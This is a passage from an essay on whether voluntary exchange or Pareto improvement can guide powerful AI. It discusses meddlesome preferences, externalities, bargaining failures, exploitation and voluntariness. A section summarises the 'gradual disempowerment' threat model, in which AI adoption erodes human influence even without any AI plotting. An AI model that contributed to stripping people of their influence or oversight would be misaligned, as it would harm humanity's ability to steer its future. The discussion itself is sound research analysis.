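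Reflection would surely remove many meddlesome preferences that rest on factual mistakes. But Cederborg replied that Bob simply sees an AI that spares heretics as unethical, much as many people think a murderer remains a murderer whatever good he does afterwards. Bob doesn't infer this from premises that someone could correct. Reflection would also have to change the mind of everyone like Bob, because one remaining objector is enough to fail the test. If one person in a million starts out like Bob, there are 8,000 of them, and changing the minds of 99.9% would still leave 8.

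A designer could adjust the procedure until it changed everyone's mind, but the procedure would then contain the designer's own view of which convictions a thoughtful person may keep. Cederborg also thinks it's dangerous to tune a procedure just to make Bob harmless when that procedure will rewrite everybody's values.

### Leaving meddlesome preferences out

It seems more honest to say that some preferences don't count. Economists already ignore some without noticing. As Cederborg points out, an economist who calls a reform a Pareto improvement doesn't ask whether it disappoints people who want heretics to burn. Sen quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill's reason for discounting such preferences, which is that a person's feeling for their own opinion is not on a par with another person's offence at it.

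The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about who else should get them. In an example that Chang discusses, a white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that if external preferences count, a person's chances depend on how much others respect or like them, and that this amounts to counting some people's wishes twice.

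The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's argument assumes what it needs to prove, because counting a wish looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin made a better argument for excluding Nazis' preferences. People who weigh everyone's preferences equally believe that everyone matters equally, so they can't be neutral about a preference that denies this. But as Chang notes, the same reasoning would exclude any preference that comes from a rival moral theory, including egalitarian ones that hardly anyone finds objectionable.

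The economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, but he counted people's care for their families and friends. Dworkin would exclude that care too, at least when it favours some people over others in the competition for scarce goods. Suppose a mother wants her son to get a job, and somebody else wants slavery to end in a country she will never visit. Dworkin would exclude both wishes, along with Bob's. Harsanyi would count both, but Bob would say that he wants justice too and feels no malice. To reject Bob's claim, someone has to judge that his idea of justice is wrong.

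A narrower rule would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. That doesn't settle the matter either, because a person may think gay relationships are immoral without thinking gay people are worth less than anyone else.

Giving meddlesome preferences less weight isn't enough. Chang points out that under utilitarianism, a large enough majority of Nazis could outweigh a small minority, however little weight each Nazi's wishes get. The problem is more serious for the Pareto standard, which has no weights and under which a single objector can block a change.

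Even a long list of exclusions may miss something. Cederborg imagines two devotees of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once took apart an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which later collapsed. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anyone harm, and their demands don't mention any person. But if each would rather have no powerful AI than one that neglects this duty, no AI can satisfy both. A designer could exclude wishes about old stones too, but many people would want an AI to count their wishes about graves, forests or endangered whales.

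### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about that person an AI adopts. He imagines a man called Steve who has no special role in building the AI. A clever AI will be good at achieving its goals for Steve, so what matters most to Steve is what those goals are. If the AI takes its goals from billions of people and Steve has no special say over the ones that concern him, he has no reason to expect it to help him rather than hurt him. Under Cederborg's proposal, Bob can still want Steve to be punished, but the AI wouldn't adopt that wish without giving Steve a say. Everyone can have this influence at once, because it governs which goals the AI adopts and doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome.

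In the book example, Lewd and Prude would each have a say over whether the AI cares what they themselves read. If that say is decisive, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. The proposal therefore keeps the liberal principle in Sen's paradox and gives up the Pareto principle where the two conflict. That's a reasonable choice, and probably the safer one for an AI with enormous power over people.

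It also requires someone to decide which preferences are about whom. A neighbour's wish for a quiet evening is partly about Steve's drum kit. A father's wish to raise his daughter without schooling is about her at least as much as about him, and she may be too young to have a view. Intef's wish is about stones. Cederborg accepts that many cases will be borderline and calls the feature necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

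A rule of voluntary exchange avoids most of these decisions, since a baker can sell Dave a cake without asking Bob. Bob has no say because property law gives him no claim to the cake or the money. A neighbour who coughs from the bakery's smoke would have no say either, unless the law gave her a right to clean air.

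## What about people who are not party to the deal?

A deal that benefits both parties is a Pareto improvement only if it leaves nobody else worse off. Suppose a cake costs a baker $12 to make and is worth $25 to Dave, who buys it for $20. The baker gains $8 and Dave gains $5. If smoke from the oven does $1 of harm to a neighbour and nobody compensates her, she has a legitimate objection, and the sale isn't a Pareto improvement, even though both parties chose it freely and together gained thirteen times what she lost.

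The baker could give her $1, keep $7, and make the sale a Pareto improvement after all. Such compensation is easy to arrange with one neighbour and one bakery, but much harder when many deals each do a little harm to many people.

### A hundred good deals that leave everyone worse off

Suppose an AI firm offers to buy recordings of how 100 translators do their work. Selling leaves a translator 10 better off, counting everything her own recording does to her. But each recording also makes the firm's AI a slightly better competitor, which costs every other translator 0.2. If k of the others sell, she ends up with

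10 − 0.2k if she sells, and −0.2k if she refuses.

Selling is better by 10 whatever the others do, so all 100 sell. Each then has 10 − 99 × 0.2 = −9.8.

Nobody lied to the translators or forced them, and each of them could have worked out these figures in advance. Refusing wouldn't have helped Clara, since with 99 others selling she would have lost 19.8 instead of 9.8. So Friedman's two conditions, freedom to refuse and reasonable information, are both met, and the translators still lose. The early deals look like successes because, as long as no more than 50 translators have sold, every seller is better off than when she started and only those who haven't sold are worse off.

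If the firm gains more than 9.8 from each recording, it could compensate everyone and still profit, but it has no reason to. An AI agent that checked only whether both sides accepted would approve all 100 sales, while one that had to avoid making any outsider worse off would reject the first.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls an AI "directly aligned" if it pursues its operator's goals, and "socially aligned" if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds that it increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so it is directly but not socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit would accept an AI that displaces some workers if it created a lot of value and society judged the balance worthwhile. A strict Pareto standard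 would rule this out because some people are harmed. Their approach is more practical, but somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses, and the Pareto standard was meant to avoid that.

### Losses that come through prices

Unlike the neighbour's cough, the translators' losses come from a fall in the price of translations. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and Korinek and Balwit put falls in wages caused by AI in the same category.

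In the perfect markets of the first welfare theorem, such losses don't make the outcome inefficient. When the price of a translation falls by $1, the translator loses $1 and her customer gains $1, so undoing the change would hurt the customer. Clara is still worse off, but her complaint is like that of a candle maker who loses business to electric light.

The gains and losses cancel out only if markets are complete and people are well informed. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that otherwise there is almost always a tax that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Car insurance roughly illustrates why. Insurers can't watch how carefully each customer drives, so insured drivers take slightly more risks, and everyone's premiums go up. Each driver ignores this because her own effect on premiums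 is tiny. A tax on something associated with careless driving, such as alcohol, might reduce premiums enough to leave drivers better off overall.

If Greenwald and Stiglitz are right, deals between two people nearly always affect outsiders. Krier accepts this but objects to the usual conclusion that governments should intervene. He argues that officials don't know enough about people's circumstances to write good rules. He has a point, because Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem shows that a helpful tax exists, but not that a government could find it or would choose it.

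### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how sensible individual choices could leave humanity as a whole with little influence over its future. It argues that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour. Companies make what workers want because workers have money to spend, and governments look after citizens who pay taxes and serve in the army.

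AI could remove that need. A company might replace its staff because its competitors have. A government might find that taxes on AI profits bring in more than taxes on wages. A lonely person might prefer an AI companion that never loses patience. Each choice makes sense to whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence even if no AI plotted against them and every system met the goal it was given.

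Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, might not work. Citizens would come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often have less reason to listen to their people.

Unlike the translators, who lost money, people in this story lose influence, including the influence they would need to refuse later deals or get a court to enforce earlier ones. So every step could satisfy a rule of voluntary exchange and still lead towards a world in which the rule no longer protects anybody.

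The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, without an estimate of how likely the outcome is. The comparison with oil also gives mixed evidence, since Norway has a great deal of oil and a responsive government. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that a country's institutions when the AI revenue arrives matter a lot. AI has improved without interruption so far, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume this will continue.

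### Coase's bargain

Supporters of voluntary exchange can answer that outsiders should become parties to the deal. This idea underlies Coase's argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which Krier builds on.

Suppose the baker's smoky oven saves him $50 a week compared with a clean one, and the smoke does $80 of harm a week to the neighbour. If she has a right to clean air, he would have to pay her at least $80 a week for permission to smoke, so he buys the clean oven. If he has a right to make smoke, she can pay him $65 a week to stop, which leaves each of them $15 a week better off than if he kept the smoky oven. Either way, he ends up using the clean oven. If the smoke did only $30 of harm a week, he would keep the smoky oven whoever held the right.

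The historian of economics Medema (2020) gives a careful modern statement of the theorem. If people are rational and transacting costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who starts with the rights. They will reach the *same* outcome only under further conditions, mainly that people's wealth doesn't affect how much they would pay or accept. (The farmer who could raise only $500 against the factory's smoke didn't meet them.)

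Krier's AI agents seem to be just what the theorem needs, but bargaining can fail even when talking is free.

### Secrets

Bargaining can fail to produce a trade that would benefit both sides, because people don't know what a deal is worth to the other side. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one seller and one buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that no bargaining rules can ensure that the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, if the ranges of possible valuations overlap, either person may walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

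Suppose Ana is selling a bicycle that she values at $50 and Ben values at $90, but neither knows the other's figure. If the price goes up when Ben admits to a higher valuation, he has a reason to understate it. Removing that reason requires charging him a price that doesn't depend on what he says, such as Ana's $50. Ana likewise has a reason to overstate her valuation unless she receives Ben's $90. Ben then pays $50 and Ana receives $90, so someone else has to put in the other $40, which equals the entire surplus from the trade.

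Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case where each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range, say from $0 to $100. Perfect trading would then require an average subsidy of about $16.67 per pair, which is also the average gain from perfect trading. Without a subsidy, the best possible rules lead to a sale only when Ben values the bicycle at least $25 more than Ana does. One way to achieve this is for both to name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if Ben's is higher. If Ana values the bicycle at $50 and Ben values it at $90, she asks for about $58, he offers about $68, and they trade at about $63. If Ben valued it at $70, he would offer $55, and they would miss a deal worth $20.

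By these figures, the best rules miss 44% of the deals that would help both sides. They lose only about 16% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

Later work slightly qualifies the result. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can be possible if people want the object more as they get richer. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that private information destroys at most half of the gains from trade when the seller's typical cost is below the buyer's typical value.

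Faster agents don't solve this problem, because a loyal agent would bluff for its user just as she would bluff for herself. Agents might help if they could prove what their users want, but Ben would rather not reveal that he would pay up to $90. Competition helps in ordinary markets because Ana can try another buyer, but the bakery's neighbour has no other bakery to bargain with over the smoke in her bedroom.

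### Free riders

When many people are affected, somebody can hold out for a bigger payment, as the households did over the flood wall. People can also stay out of an agreement and still benefit from it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem among companies that replace workers with AI.

One of their illustrations, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, has seven competing firms. AI does a task for $30, so it saves the firm $70. The worker it replaces recovers 30% of her lost pay elsewhere and loses the other $70, half of which she would have spent on the seven firms' products. The firms together therefore lose $35 in sales, but the firm that automated the task bears only $5 of this. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, which eventually makes the firm stop. The model's equations give these results for every 100 tasks:

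| | Tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit | Workers' income (originally $10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide together | 35 | +$613 | $7,550 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65 | +$163 | $5,450 |

Both the owners and the workers do better if the firms hold back, so moving from the second row to the first is a Pareto improvement. But each firm does best by automating 65 tasks regardless of what the others do.

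Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider whether workers with AI bargaining agents could fix this. An agent could get its user a bigger severance payment, which would help somewhat. But much of the harm falls on rival firms, and a worker's deal with her own employer doesn't cover them. The firms could make a deal among themselves, but each would want to break it, and none can easily check how much the others have automated.

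The paper concludes that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. That distinction is partly a matter of definition, since the cost of enforcing an agreement usually counts as a transaction cost. AI might lower the cost of monitoring, but enforcement alone wouldn't be enough. If six firms sign a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, they each automate 40 tasks. The seventh still automates 65 and gains $913, compared with $613 if it had joined, so every firm would prefer to be the one that stays out.

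In the model, a tax of $30 on each automated task produces the better outcome. This result depends on displaced workers earning less afterwards. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much. The model shows that the trap is possible, but it would take measurements to show that companies are in it.

A natural reply is to make the contract take effect only if enough people sign. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines such contracts in discussing how to pay for things that many people value for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose the translators agree not to sell their recordings, on condition that all 100 sign. Nobody can then benefit by staying out, but a single refusal ruins the agreement. If each translator independently has a 99% chance of signing, the chance that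 all of them sign is only 37%.

Suppose instead that 90 signatures are enough. If exactly 90 sign and the other 10 sell, each signer loses 2, which is much better than losing 9.8. But each seller gains 8.2, so everyone hopes to be one of the 10.

Forethought had expected superintelligent AI to make voluntary contracts of this kind work, but came to doubt it. Advanced technology might even let people free-ride in a new way, by altering their own minds to stop caring about the shared goal so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours keeping governments that can collect taxes.

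### Removing one obstacle among several

Suppose that selling a recording used to take each translator time and trouble worth 11, so nobody would have sold one for a gain of 10. Then AI agents make selling effortless, but the 100 translators still cannot all reach an agreement. They all sell, and each ends up 9.8 worse off than before.

This is an example of the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. When several of the conditions for an efficient market fail, fixing one of them can make the result better or worse. The theory therefore doesn't justify keeping every transaction cost, but it does mean we can't infer that people will be better off just because agents reduce those costs.

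One real example is job applications written with AI, which save applicants time but, as *The Coasean Singularity?* points out, also make screening more expensive for employers. Suppose writing an application used to take $20 worth of an applicant's time. People applied only when their chance at the job was worth at least that much. If AI makes applying free, they also apply when their chance is worth $1, even though reading the application costs the employer $3. Applicants who would have applied anyway save $20 each, so the overall effect depends on how many new applications arrive.

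The paper predicts that online platforms will respond by restoring some costs, for instance by charging people to post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI systems for each page they collect.

### Krier's answer

Krier has thought about many of these problems, and his essay contains a remedy for most of them.

For pollution, he imagines an agent planning a delivery truck's route. A family on one street has a child with asthma, so their agent asks for a high "clean air fee". The truck's agent pays it or takes another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents on the street drop their fees at once. A flat ban on diesel would treat the delivery truck and the vehicle taking her to hospital alike.

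He proposes instant coalitions for people who are too weak to bargain individually. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could jointly name a single price. This addresses an injustice, since a company can pollute a poor district more easily than a rich one. But the residents' agents still have to agree on the price and on how to share the money, and each has a reason to exaggerate its user's suffering.

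To deal with holdouts, Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says that exaggerating wouldn't increase anyone's payment, because everyone receives the same price, but the owner whose answer sets that price could raise it by exaggerating. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth needs $30,000. If all ten must agree to a common price, it has to be at least $30,000. If the tenth suspects that the developer would pay each owner up to $50,000, she may well ask for $45,000.

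Krier's other defence is a tax on whatever value people claim. At a rate of 1%, someone who says her house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but a widow who honestly wouldn't leave her home for $10 million would owe the same amount. Krier adds that a group that vetoes a project should reimburse everyone who loses out as a result, such as people who would have had lower rents.

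These ideas are reasonable, but they move away from voluntary exchange, because a person who has to pay for saying no is not entirely free to refuse. Krier's position ends up close to those of Forethought and of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who also rely on taxes, although he would have the agents discover most of the prices.

### Harms without a price

Krier leaves catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens to the state because he thinks nobody can put a price on them. He is mainly thinking of people who intend harm and wouldn't care about the fee. Pricing also works badly for careless people. Suppose a laboratory's research has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and we value each life at $1 million. The fair fee is then $800 billion a year, which would effectively ban the research. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the fee is $800 million, which a rich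 company might pay. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell which fee is right. The company also couldn't wait and pay for the damage afterwards, because nobody would be alive to compensate. The same reasoning applies to a company whose AI system might cause a catastrophe, even if all its customers are satisfied with their contracts.

### How AI agents have done so far

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, the blogger Rohit and the economist Alex Imas describe a simple test they ran to see whether AI agents can find each other and make deals. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

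Barter worked with a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Barter gets difficult quickly because two agents can swap only if each has what the other wants. If Ana wants Ben's good, Ben wants Clara's and Clara wants Ana's, no swap between two of them satisfies both. The number of possible pairs also grows, from 1 with two agents to 66 with twelve.

Rohit and Imas then tried other arrangements. A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs helped little, and the agents never came to use the IOUs as money, although they could explain in conversation why money would be useful. When the experimenters supplied money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

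The experiment is small, and newer models may do better at barter. But it also tested an easy case, in which the exchange worked perfectly and no trade harmed an outsider. The agents succeeded once people had built the right institution for them. This supports Krier's view that agents need a framework, but it gives no reason to think they would build one themselves.

Agents can also miss deals for silly reasons. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a creator's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a customer's agent that leaves after two. They never reach an agreement, even if both users would have been happy with the discounted price. A human negotiator would probably notice the problem.

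The internet provides a longer record of what happens when transactions become easier. *The Coasean Singularity?* notes that many economists expected online search to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. The paper suggests that sellers may respond to AI shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. It leaves open whether AI agents will make people better off on balance.

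### Those who cannot bargain

All of these remedies assume that the people affected can have an agent. Many can't, and the most numerous of them haven't been born.

Suppose two companies agree to a project that makes both rich but poisons a region's groundwater from 2150. Nobody alive today loses, so the deal is a Pareto improvement if only present people count. It seems obvious that future people should count too, but they are hard to count under the Pareto standard.

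But the deal affects who those future people will be. A large project changes where people live and whom they meet, and a child conceived even a month later would be a different child. After a century or so, perhaps everyone in the region owes their existence to the project. Say their lives have a value of 20, on a scale where anything above 0 is worth living. Without the project, other people would have lived there, with lives worth 80. The people who drink the poisoned water can't say the project left them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. So no one counts as a loser under the standard, although the project plainly made the future worse.

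The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It affects any standard that counts harm only when particular people are worse off, and it is especially serious for AI, which could almost completely change who is born. Human extinction is an even starker case because it would prevent an enormous number of lives, but by this standard the people who never came to exist have lost nothing.

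A government could appoint an AI agent to speak for future people, but somebody would have to tell the agent what those people will want. Competition also wouldn't keep the agent loyal, because people who don't exist yet can't switch to another agent.

Animals have preferences, but they own nothing and can't sign anything. When a farm sells eggs to a supermarket, both gain, but the caged hens have no part in the deal. At the moment, hens have a say only through people who care about them. If designers leave out preferences about how others live, to silence fanatics like Bob, they also leave out the wishes of people who want hens to have more space. Designers could avoid this by counting the hens' own preferences directly, but then much ordinary trade would no longer be a Pareto improvement. Forethought raises a related worry about the far future. If only humans decide what to fund, they may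 fill the universe with happy humans even if other kinds of mind could get more joy or freedom from the same resources.

AIs may also belong on this list, though nobody knows whether they have preferences that matter morally. Suppose a customer pays a company to run 1,000 copies of an AI for a day and then delete them. The copies aren't parties to the contract, and like the people of 2150, they exist only because of it. Barnett's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts would let an AI that is already running bargain for itself, but it wouldn't help copies that don't exist until the customer and the company have signed.

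## Can a deal that helps both sides still be unfair?

A deal that both parties knowingly accept and that affects no one else is a Pareto improvement and a voluntary exchange, but many people would still object to some deals of this kind. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert is close to dying of thirst when she meets a man with a spare bottle of water. He asks $1,000 for it, and she pays. Both are better off, since she values her life more than $1,000 and he values $1,000 more than the bottle.

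Clara's job is a less dramatic case. She was heading for an income of 30 when the company whose AI took her customers offered her 50 to check the AI's output. Suppose her work is worth 130 to the company. Any salary between 30 and 130 leaves both sides better off, so the surplus is 100. At 50, Clara gets 20 of it and the company gets 80.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Exploiting someone, in the sense that interests most philosophers, means taking unfair advantage of them. Alan Wertheimer pointed out that exploitation can leave its victim better off, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses the hiker to illustrate this. She is better off than if she had never met the man, but worse off than if he had charged her a fair price.

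It is hard to say what a fair price would be. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, splitting the surplus equally would mean charging her about $500,000 for the water. At $1,000, she already gets 99.9% of the surplus. Wertheimer proposed using the price the water would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. In 1695, John Locke made a similar argument. He thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at the going price in a town close to famine, but could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

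Wertheimer's standard works well for the hiker, because the man can charge $1,000 only if nobody else is selling water nearby. It helps Clara less, because if thousands of displaced translators want checking jobs, a competitive salary may be barely above 30.

Even if everyone agrees that a price is unfair, there is a puzzle about why charging it is wrong. Wertheimer called the key step the "nonworseness claim", and Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes his original statement of it. Applied to Clara, the argument goes like this:

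1. The company has a right not to hire Clara at all.
2. Hiring her at 50 is better for both of them than not hiring her, and she agrees to it.
3. So hiring her at 50 can't be morally worse than not hiring her.
4. Since it isn't wrong not to hire her, it can't be seriously wrong to hire her at 50.

Wertheimer himself rejected this argument, but the philosopher Matt Zwolinski has defended its conclusion. Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argues that sharply raising the price of necessities after a disaster isn't wrong and doesn't reflect badly on the seller's character, and that laws against it are unjustified. Suppose a hurricane cuts off a town's electricity, and someone drives in with a truckload of generators and sells them at twice the usual price. He has done more for the town than the people who stayed at home, and nobody blames them. Zwolinski thinks it would be unfair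 to place an extra duty on him when he is already doing more than morality requires. Zwolinski (2009), in *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, adds that critics have to compare high prices with realistic alternatives, and that the alternatives one critic proposed would be less just than market prices.

This is a good defence of the man with the generators, especially since high prices encourage other people to bring more, but a weaker one of the man in the desert. Hardly anyone carries spare water into a desert to sell to lost hikers, so a high price doesn't bring them more water.

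Faraci replies that this argument leaves out fairness. The complaint is that the deal is unfair, and nobody disputes that the worker benefits. He compares the argument to claiming that a forced deal can't be wrong as long as everyone gains from it, which would leave out consent. He defends what he calls the "Reasonable View", that an employer can act wrongly by paying too little even though outsiders shouldn't do anything that would end the arrangement. The employer could pay more, whereas an outsider may only be able to stop the deal or leave it alone. Faraci seems right, because the nonworseness argument compares hiring Clara at 50 with not hiring her and leaves out the option of hiring her at 80.

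Someone could also accept the third step and draw the opposite conclusion, that refusing to deal is worse than it looks. The man in the desert arguably has a duty to help the hiker, so walking past her would be wrong too. But few people think a company has a duty to hire every translator it could profitably employ.

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that people can waive their claim to a fair price. He once considered selling an old smartwatch to his neighbour for $20, when $75 would have been fair, but gave it to her instead. If he may sell the watch for $75 or give it away, he argues, he may also accept an unfair $20. On this view, the company doesn't wrong Clara by paying her 50 if she validly consents to it. For Ferguson, wrongful exploitation therefore requires something that invalidates consent, such as fraud, coercion or pressure that keeps a person from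 thinking clearly.

If Ferguson is right, voluntary exchange is a better target for AI than it first appears, because valid consent also resolves the unfairness. But he gave the watch away out of generosity, whereas Clara takes 50 because the company won't pay more. Ferguson replies to this objection that the other party often can't tell why someone accepts a price, so whether that party acted wrongly would be a matter of luck. That may be true of strangers trading watches online, but a company that has replaced a translator's customers has a fairly good idea why she is accepting half her old income.

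### What determines the split

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash offered a way to predict the split, the bargaining solution that Dalrymple's plan for a powerful AI also uses. Let x be the company's part of the 100, a what the company gets without a deal, and b what Clara gets without one, measured from her income of 30. If both sides value every unit of money equally, the solution maximises the product of their gains,

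(x − a)(100 − x − b), which gives x = (100 + a − b) / 2.

In other words, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The result depends heavily on their alternatives:

| Situation | a | b | Company's part | Clara's part | Clara's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has another option | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| The company can get 60 by hiring someone else | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
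| The company can make Clara 40 worse off if she refuses | 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 | 60 |

The 40 in the last row might be the cost of fighting a baseless lawsuit. Most people would consider that a threat, and the company's ability to hire someone else ordinary competition. But all three splits pass the Pareto test, even when compared with the 30 Clara would have if the company left her alone. The predicted salary would fall below 30 only if the company threatened her with a loss of more than 100.

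Under the formula, the company gains 1 for every 2 by which it improves its own alternatives or worsens Clara's. Clara can gain in the same way. If she and the other translators form a union and refuse to undercut each other, the company can no longer get 60 elsewhere, and her predicted salary rises from 50 to 80.

Being poor can also weaken a bargainer. Suppose neither side has another option, but the first few units of income matter most to Clara, so her utility is the square root of her gain. Nash's solution then gives her 33 of the 100, not 50, because she has more to fear from losing the deal.

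Nash derived his solution from four conditions: the bargainers leave no mutual gain unused, the units in which someone measures utility don't affect the result, two people in identical positions get the same, and removing options the bargainers wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing. These are plausible conditions for rational bargaining, but none of them concerns how the bargainers came to be in their positions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, burglars empty a tourist's hotel room and leave her only her phone. She needs cash immediately, so she would accept as little as $100, and the only buyer she can find would pay up to $200. Nash's solution is $150, although with more time she might have sold the phone for $1,000, so the buyer benefits from a robbery he had no part in.

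A rule against low offers can sometimes help the weaker side. If neither side has another option, the company would still hire Clara under a minimum salary of 80, because it would still gain 50. If it can gain 60 elsewhere, it won't pay her more than 70. A minimum of 65 would raise her salary, but the company wouldn't hire her if the minimum were 80. Whoever sets the minimum has to know the company's alternatives, which the company has a reason to exaggerate.

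### Why people turn down gains

People sometimes refuse a deal that would leave them with more money, and economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10. If the other player accepts, they split it that way, and if she rejects it, both get nothing. In experiments since the early 1980s, most proposers have offered $4 or $5, and responders have often rejected offers of $1, which someone who cared only about the money would accept.

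Resentment may explain some of these refusals. Suppose the proposer keeps $9 and offers the responder $1. If each dollar he gets bothers her more than a ninth as much as a dollar of her own pleases her, she would rather both get nothing, so the split isn't an improvement by her own preferences. An AI designer who excludes preferences about how other people fare would have to treat her refusal as a mistake.

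She may also have a strategic reason to refuse, apart from any resentment. Proposers who know that she accepts anything will offer her $1, while those who know that she always rejects less than $4 will offer $4. Her policy of rejecting less than $4 costs her $1 whenever a proposer doesn't know about it and offers $1, but it earns her $3 more whenever the proposer does know. On average, she gains from the policy as long as more than a quarter of proposers know about it.

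A more flexible policy is to accept the $9 and $1 split slightly less than five times in nine. A proposer who asks for $9 then gets a little less than $5 on average, so he would do better to propose an equal split. Unlike always refusing, this policy lets some deals go through when two people honestly disagree about what is fair.

This matters for AI agents because other agents may be able to test them thousands of times or even read their instructions. If an agent accepted every Pareto improvement, everyone who found this out would offer it the least they could. An agent that only has to respect voluntary exchange can refuse, but the other side can adopt a policy too. If a company's agent has committed to accepting no less than $9, and Clara's agent has committed to rejecting anything under $4, both get nothing.

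A policy of refusing also harms some people much more than others. The responder in an experiment loses a dollar, whereas the hiker would die the first time she refused.

### Choosing without an acceptable alternative

The man in the desert didn't force the hiker to buy his water, but it seems odd to say that she freely chose to pay $1,000. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that this kind of pressure is everywhere in a market economy and that it comes from property law. A hungry man with no money can't take bread from a shop, because the law protects the shopkeeper's property. If he owns nothing he can sell or live on, he has to accept some employer's terms to eat.

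Hale called this coercion, but he didn't think all of it was bad. In his sense, workers also coerce employers when they withhold their labour. He argued that the law always affects how much pressure each side can put on the other, even when it leaves them to bargain. When a court decides whether a company must pay to train its AI on Clara's translations, it also changes what she and the company can each get without a deal.

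G. A. Cohen, who criticised Nozick's account of property, agreed that workers lack freedom but thought they lack it as a group. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone can pick it up and leave, but the door will let only one person out. Each of the ten is free to leave as long as the others don't try, but they can't all leave. Now suppose 100,000 translators lose their work and there are 1,000 vacancies for nurses. A company could truthfully tell each translator that she might have become a nurse. An AI agent that checked their alternatives one by one could conclude that each had a reasonable way out, even though at least 99,000 of them couldn't have taken it.

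The philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes freedom from voluntariness. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two of her examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave, but stays because she would die on the way. Nobody is stopping her, so she is free to leave, but her choice to stay isn't voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she can't cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there. For Olsaretti, a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative.

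Whether an option is acceptable doesn't depend on the chooser's opinion, so someone who thinks only champagne is drinkable still chooses champagne voluntarily. But her beliefs about the facts do matter. In one of Colburn's cases, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. Her choice is non-voluntary even though the gun is empty.

On Olsaretti's definition, a deal can be voluntary but unfair, or fair but non-voluntary. If Clara can live decently on 30, she takes the job voluntarily, even if 50 is unfairly low. If the man in the desert charges the hiker only $2 for water, the price is fair, but her choice is non-voluntary because she buys the water to avoid dying. An AI agent that refused every non-voluntary deal would let her die of thirst.

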